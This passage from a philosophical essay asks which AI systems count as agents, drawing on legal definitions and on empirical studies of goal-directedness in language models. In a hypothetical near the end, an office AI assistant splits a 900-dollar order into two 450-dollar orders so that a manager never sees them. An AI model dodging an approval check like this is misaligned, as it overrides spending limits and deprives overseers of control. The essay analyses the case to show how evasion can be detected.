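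Timaite and Castelle's account can explain why people disagree about what is an agent, and the warning about blame is reasonable whether or not the account is right. But if agency were only a matter of attribution, a community that attributed it to hurricanes could not be mistaken. The account also seems to presuppose agents, because people do the attributing, and their own agency would have to be attributed by someone else, and so on. Timaite and Castelle could reply that people make one another agents by mutual recognition, which would make the account circular instead of regressive. That might work for people, but bacteria swam toward food long before anyone existed to recognise them as agents.

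Attribution is more plausible as an account of legal agency, which is the capacity to create rights and duties through one's own actions. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, classifies agency as moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight types. A company is a conventional example of legal, collective, non-human agency. Holding a whole nation morally responsible for an atrocity is more contentious, and would make the nation a moral, collective, human agent. Individual non-human agency is controversial in both its moral and legal forms.

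Fourie points out that we can't tell from a profile of a system's abilities which type of agency it has. But we can't tell from the typology whether something acts, either. All eight types are moral or legal, so a bacterium swimming toward sugar fits none of them, and a hare could fit only in one of the controversial ones. A company can sign a contract because the law allows it to, and it could lose that power if the law changed, but a hare can run away from a fox regardless of the law.

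## Which AI systems count as agents

Whether a program can buy a plane ticket also depends on the law, since somebody has to count as the buyer. Programs that buy things are now sold to the public. For example, Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's Dots can send email and make purchases. The companies that sell these programs call them agents, but most accounts of agency were written before such programs existed.

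### What the trade and the law mean by the word

Software firms use the word broadly. Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *(No) Separation of Concerns*, quote a popular definition of AI agents as autonomous programs that perform specific tasks. A program that backs up files every night fits this definition. Cheong and colleagues point out that philosophers mean something rather different by agency.

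Usage also varies among specialists. In *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*, Ranisch and Salloch (2026) call a single system that performs specific tasks an "AI agent" and a coordinated network of them "agentic AI", but they note that other writers treat the terms as equivalent. For engineers, the typical case is narrower than the popular definition. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) describes a system that receives a high-level goal in words, then plans and acts to achieve it, with a language model guiding each step.

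The model may be only one part of an AI agent. According to *Context Engineering* (2026), a company can replace the model and keep the same agent, because the tools, memory and policies do not depend on which model is running. This is a reasonable way to keep track of a product, but it is little help in predicting the agent's behavior, which is likely to change when the model is replaced.

The US Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act of 2000 defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means used to initiate an action, or to respond to an electronic record, without anyone reviewing what it does at the time. The definition doesn't require goals, learning or beliefs. The thermostat that Dennett imagined buying its own fuel would qualify if it placed orders without such review. An electronic agent can take part in making a valid contract if its action is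 legally attributable to the person whom the contract binds, but it is never itself a party to the contract.

The European Union's AI Act (2024) defines "AI system" but not "agent". Under the Act, an AI system works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. It may or may not adapt after release. An image classifier that only labels pictures qualifies. The definition determines which systems the Act's rules can apply to, and a court can use it without deciding whether a program acts.

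### The verdicts

Five systems show how the accounts differ. The first is a Go program with a frozen policy, which is the usual outcome for programs that learn from rewards, according to *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025). The second is a chatbot that answers a single question and stops. The third is a language model that plans, uses tools and reads the results in a loop until it finishes a task, while the model itself stays the same. The fourth is a variant of the third that keeps learning after its release, so its earlier work changes the model it runs on later. The fifth is a team of tool-using models that divide a job among themselves.

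Most of the verdicts below apply a criterion to systems that its author never discussed.

| An agent is a system that ... | Frozen Go program | Chatbot, one answer | Model with tools | The same, still learning | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| has beliefs and desires that cause what it does (Davidson) | No | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| pursues a goal and affects what it senses later (Franklin and Graesser) | Yes, during a game | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
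| goals explain better than a mechanical rule does (Dennett) | Yes | Arguably | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it has a common goal |
| would change its policy if its actions had different effects (Kenton and colleagues) | No | No | Depends on what counts as its policy | Yes | Possibly |
| maintains itself (Barandiaran and colleagues) | No | No | No | No | No |
| has learned to act for the sake of later results (Butlin) | Yes | Depends on its training | Yes, if it trained on whole tasks | Yes | Only if it trained as a team |
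| is an organism using its central capacities (Burge) | No | No | No | No | No |
| responds to opportunities for reaching goals of its own (Fulda) | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| settles what nothing earlier had settled (Steward) | No | No | No | No | No |
| has five elements, from perception to feedback (*When Intelligence Becomes Agency*) | Probably | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Probably |

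The AI system that keeps learning counts as an agent under more accounts of agency than the other systems do. It qualifies under every account that doesn't require an organism, an open future, real beliefs or goals of its own.

Davidson's row is harder to fill in than it would have been ten years ago. He required language, which excluded dogs, but chatbots produce language fluently. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod's argument that a model's words really are about things, because it produces them using a mapping between its internal states and the world. The overview argues that this would not show that the model uses the mapping intentionally, so it gives us no reason to attribute mental states to the model. This reply seems right as far as it goes, since a sentence can be about Paris even if whatever produced it has no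 thoughts about Paris. The overview finds no strong evidence that language models have the kinds of agency people attribute to them.

### A player that has stopped learning

Butlin holds that programs trained by reinforcement learning are agents, and his main example is DQN, which learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score. DQN estimates how many points will eventually follow from each action in each situation. After every action it compares its old estimate with what it has just found out:

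error = reward + γ × (estimate for the best next action) − (old estimate)

Here γ is a number, usually a little below 1, that makes later points count for less. Suppose that climbing a ladder scores nothing, but the program estimates that the best action at the top will earn 100 points. If γ is 0.9 and the program's old estimate for climbing was 10, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80, so it raises the estimate. It learns to climb ladders because doing so leads to points later. Butlin regards this as instrumental behaviour, which an image classifier can't learn.

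Kenton and his co-authors would say that DQN stops being an agent when it stops learning, because it would keep climbing ladders even if they began to lead nowhere. Butlin's criterion is about how the program came to behave as it does, whereas theirs is about what it would do next. The example of an old dog that can no longer learn counts against their verdict. When the dog goes to the kitchen at dinner time, it is surely still doing something, even if it would keep going there for weeks after the family moved its bowl.

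A program that searches ahead is a better candidate than DQN on both views. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that programs that search ahead using a model of their environment can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons. Such a program can also adapt a little without further learning. If someone changed the scoring rule in a Go program's search, the program would choose different moves near the end of a game, where it can calculate the result, but earlier in the game it would still rely on evaluations learned under the old rule.

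*Agency in Humans and AI*, by the computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton, uses a less demanding standard. It argues that there is little reason to deny that a robot vacuum cleaner is an agent if it learns a map of the room and starts itself when the floor is dusty, as long as we remember how limited its agency is. It also argues that agency helps a system learn, using the example of AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero improved as its developers removed human input, because it could then learn from the results of its own moves.

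### Language models, with and without tools

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) makes the most detailed case against counting language models as agents. It applies the three conditions that Barandiaran helped to formulate in 2009 for agency in bacteria and other organisms.

On individuality, they say it is hard even to identify the system. It might be the text passing through the model, the fixed operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is processing. None of these produces or sustains itself. On normativity, the measure of error that shapes a model during training comes from outside, and nothing in the model is at risk if it fails. As evidence, they say that models can often find mistakes in their earlier answers when asked, but do not notice them otherwise. This evidence is weaker now, since models that write out their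 reasoning often correct themselves unprompted. But the argument holds without it, because an uncorrected mistake still does the model no harm.

Barandiaran and Almendros only partly deny that a language model is the source of its actions. A prompt starts the model, which then follows a fixed, though probabilistic, path. However, each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next word. If a chatbot's own text counts as its surroundings, one could even say that it affects what it later senses within a single answer. Barandiaran and Almendros think that memory, planning and tools strengthen this feedback. They compare a bare model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and regains some control of his life by writing notes to himself.

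The comparison suggests a weaker conclusion than theirs, because the man in the film is an agent in spite of his amnesia. A lack of lasting internal memory therefore can't by itself rule out agency in a language model that keeps notes. Barandiaran and Almendros could answer that the man has a living body and concerns of his own. Their case then depends, like Jaeger's claim that algorithms act only for others, on the premise that nothing is at stake for the program. They also concede that it is difficult to deny agency to language models if one thinks of the mind as information processing. They propose calling ChatGPT an "interlocutor automaton", something that can hold a conversation and carry out tasks without being an agent.

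*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* reaches a more favourable conclusion by grading how systems choose actions, represent outcomes and adapt. A language model tracks a conversation and adapts to it, but represents outcomes only as correlations between prompts and responses. A self-driving car represents outcomes better because it models the effects of steering and braking. According to the paper, tools should make up for some of what the language model lacks. This is plausible because a model that edits a program and runs it can observe what the edit does, instead of relying on what usually follows such edits in its training data.

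Tools also complicate the adaptation test. Suppose an engineer secretly swaps the commands for archiving and deleting a file. A model runs the usual archive command on a test file, gets output showing that the file is gone, and then uses the other command to archive. It has adapted to a change in the effects of its actions, though nothing in the model itself has changed. As with the mouse on the ice, whether it passes the test depends on what counts as its policy. It passes if its policy is what it does during this task, but fails if its policy is the rule that maps the whole record of the task to its next command, because that rule hasn't changed.

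Whether a model meets Butlin's criterion depends on how it learned. In the first stage of training, a language model predicts the next word of a text and an algorithm corrects it, much as in training an image classifier. The prediction doesn't affect which text the model sees next. Later stages often reward whole answers or completed tasks. The model can then learn to take an early step because it leads to a good result, which is what Butlin requires. Two chatbots could therefore give the same answer even though only one counts as an agent.

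*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* counts a system as an agent, however capable it is, only if it has five elements: perception, intent, some weighing of what matters, constraint and feedback. Under this definition, a coding assistant that completes a task for a developer is an agent, but a thermostat is not, because it only compares temperatures. The line between comparing and weighing is not that clear, though. A heating controller that lets the bedrooms cool so that the pipes don't freeze ranks one need above another, which seems to be a simple form of weighing.

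### Teams

Ranisch and Salloch describe a hypothetical case in which a network of programs cares for a patient with pelvic pain. One program acts as general practitioner, others handle surgery, radiology and pathology, and others handle scheduling and insurance. Ranisch and Salloch say that such a network takes actions rather than just providing information. For example, it could order a test even though no single program decided on the whole course of treatment.

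A team is more likely to be an agent if it makes up for what its members fail to do. If the radiology program stops working and the others find another way to get the scan read, the team is pursuing a result that doesn't depend on any one member. There is less reason to call the team an agent if each program simply passes its output to the next, as on an assembly line. Having agents as members isn't enough, since a crowd at a bus stop has them too.

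An assembly line can also be less reliable than any of its parts. Ranisch and Salloch say that the weakest link limits the whole chain, and they also warn that errors compound along it. If six programs each get their step right 95 per cent of the time, independently, and one error spoils the result, the chain succeeds only about 74 per cent of the time (0.95⁶).

### How fully models pursue the goals they are given

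Several of these verdicts assume that a language model pursues the goal in its prompt. Researchers have begun to measure how far this is true. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate pursuing a goal from being good at it. Their score is

(actual result − random result) / (best result the model's abilities allow − random result)

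A score of 1 means that the model makes full use of its abilities, even if those are poor.

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement was typically off by about a tenth of the block's height. The researchers also had the model do the measuring alone and recorded its errors. They then simulated which towers a builder with those errors would choose.

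With five blocks, a random pair makes a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and the two tallest make one of 17.5. Suppose a model measures the blocks well enough to build a tower of 17.3 centimetres but averages 16.5. Its score is (16.5 − 15) / (17.3 − 15) = 0.65.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs of each task for three, four and five blocks. Most models did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and continued without doing so. Three of its five readings were above 10 centimetres, though no block could be that large.

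Models did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that their answer didn't matter, but encouragement did not close the gap. They ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a stable property of each model. Much more capable models have appeared since, so the scores themselves are mostly of historical interest. Everitt and colleagues also left out models that reason at length before acting, because these often invented the environment's replies.

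A model with a low score may still have goals. Everitt and colleagues point out that training may also have taught it to be brief or to finish quickly, which would compete with careful measuring. A high score doesn't show that something is an agent. An ordinary thermostat makes full use of its one sensor and one switch, so it would presumably score 1 for keeping a room within its set temperature range.

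*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* also examined a model's internals. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, a small model from OpenAI, move through text mazes one step at a time. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were toward the key. It may have gone for the key because keys are usually useful in games.

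The researchers then trained a second, much smaller network to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. This network identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly and placed the model and its goal roughly where they were. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one, which suggests that the model often pursued the goal with a mistaken picture of the maze. Some of those matches must be due to chance, though, since two of the four possible moves often lead toward a given square. The researchers also did not establish that the model uses this picture, because changing its internal activity at a single layer did not reliably change its moves.

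These experiments concern assigned goals. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether models also work toward outcomes they appear to prefer. They had seven models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as two policies or saving the lives of people from different countries. The choices were so consistent that a ranking the researchers fitted to some of a model's choices predicted its other choices with an average accuracy of 94 per cent.

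Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. The researchers told the model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked high in one version of the prompt and low in a matching version. Three other language models, which were not told which outcome would be funded, judged which entry was better. The researchers also varied the prompts in other ways for comparison.

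| Prompt being tested | Compared with | How often its entry won |
|---|---|---|
| Winning funds an outcome the model ranks high | Winning funds one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| An appeal to try hard | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Winning funds something harmful | No sponsor | 40.5% |

The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference, although the second row shows that the models could do better when a prompt told them to. This is close to an adaptation test, since the researchers changed what success would bring about and the work stayed the same. In the last row, however, the models did worse when success would fund something harmful. Perhaps they cared about the result, or perhaps words about harm triggered a reluctance learned in training, regardless of the result. Researchers could test this by keeping the words about harm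 in the prompt but saying that the money will go elsewhere.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any such work can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether it examines a model's behaviour or its internals. The experiments depend on choices, such as which goal to score and which abilities count as relevant. But after Zhou and Ackerman had made those choices, the result could still have proved them wrong.

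### What the definition is for

Suppose an office has a tool-using AI assistant that orders supplies, and a manager must approve any order above 500 dollars. The assistant needs 900 dollars' worth of paper and places two orders for 450 dollars each, so the manager never sees them. Whether we should call the assistant an agent depends on what we want to know. We can use different standards for different purposes without being inconsistent, as long as we apply the same standard to every system for each purpose.

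To predict what its AI assistant will do next, an office needs to know whether the assistant split its orders to avoid needing a manager's approval. The office could make approval instant and see whether the splitting stops, or block split orders and see whether the assistant finds another way round the manager. If the assistant finds another way, the office should treat it as an agent, because the office can predict its behaviour better from its goal than from a list of its past tricks. This holds even if the goal came from a user and the assistant isn't alive. It also matters little whether the model is frozen, since a frozen model can get round many obstacles within one task. Continued learning matters for safety testing, because last month's test may no longer apply.

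Wrongly deciding that the assistant is not an agent could do harm here, because the office would fix one loophole and let the assistant keep its credit card. Everitt and colleagues note that an AI system must be excessively goal-directed before it would use unsafe means to reach a distant goal. Wrongly counting the assistant as an agent can also cause problems. If it splits orders only because the shop's website rejects those above 500 dollars, an office that suspects a scheme to get around the manager will watch for the wrong thing. Similarly, someone who inferred hidden ambitions from the rankings that Zhou and Ackerman collected would have prepared for behaviour that did not appear in the writing tasks.

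Assigning responsibility calls for a stricter standard. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, counts someone as morally responsible for an action if it is appropriate to praise, blame or punish them for it. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself and regard its actions as its own. On this view, language models don't stand behind what they produce or act for reasons. Butlin would say that at least some programs that search ahead do act for reasons. But a program could act for reasons in his sense and still be unable to make amends or keep a promise, so the assistant can count as an agent when we are predicting its behavior but not when we are assigning blame.

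Someone is still responsible for the paper the office's assistant bought. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* assigns responsibility to whoever has given the system a mandate, meaning an authorization to do certain things for them that they can withdraw. If there is no mandate, the owner, who can shut the system down, remains responsible. This rule is sensible for the office, which authorized the assistant to shop, but it is harder to apply when the people with authority can't realistically check the work. Cheong and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant that, in adding a feature, also decides how long the feature will keep people's data. If a developer approves the change without noticing, nobody may have made that decision deliberately. Cheong and colleagues advise teams to decide in advance which choices a program must refer to a person, and to record who approved what.

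Holding the assistant itself responsible would excuse the office and the seller and blame something that can't pay for the paper. Treating the assistant as if it were a stapler would put all the blame on the last person to use it, who may have had no way to foresee what it would do. If a future program could make commitments and answer for them, refusing to hold it responsible would also be a mistake, but it would matter less as long as a person or company remained liable.

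A thing has moral status if we owe it consideration for its own sake, and this may have little to do with acting. A frozen Go program does far more than a newborn baby, but the baby matters a great deal and nothing can be good or bad for the program. The assistant's moral status depends on whether anything can be good or bad for it, and we can learn almost nothing about that from how it buys paper. Of the main accounts of agency, the one based on self-maintenance comes closest to this question, and the assistant doesn't maintain itself. But a bacterium does, and few people think they owe anything to a bacterium, so self-maintenance can't be sufficient for moral status. Whether it is necessary is disputed, because many philosophers think moral status depends on the capacity to feel, and some of them think a machine could feel without maintaining itself.

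Zhou and Ackerman's result is a reason for caution about treating a model's stated preferences as evidence that it wants anything. If those preferences don't affect what the model does, they are only a weak sign. They don't prove that it wants nothing, since a person can also prefer one charity to another and write no better for the one they prefer. People who wrongly conclude that an AI assistant has interests may hesitate to shut down a faulty program, or spend resources on its comfort that could have helped a person or an animal. The harm from wrongly concluding that it has none could be very large, because a company can run a million copies of it at once.
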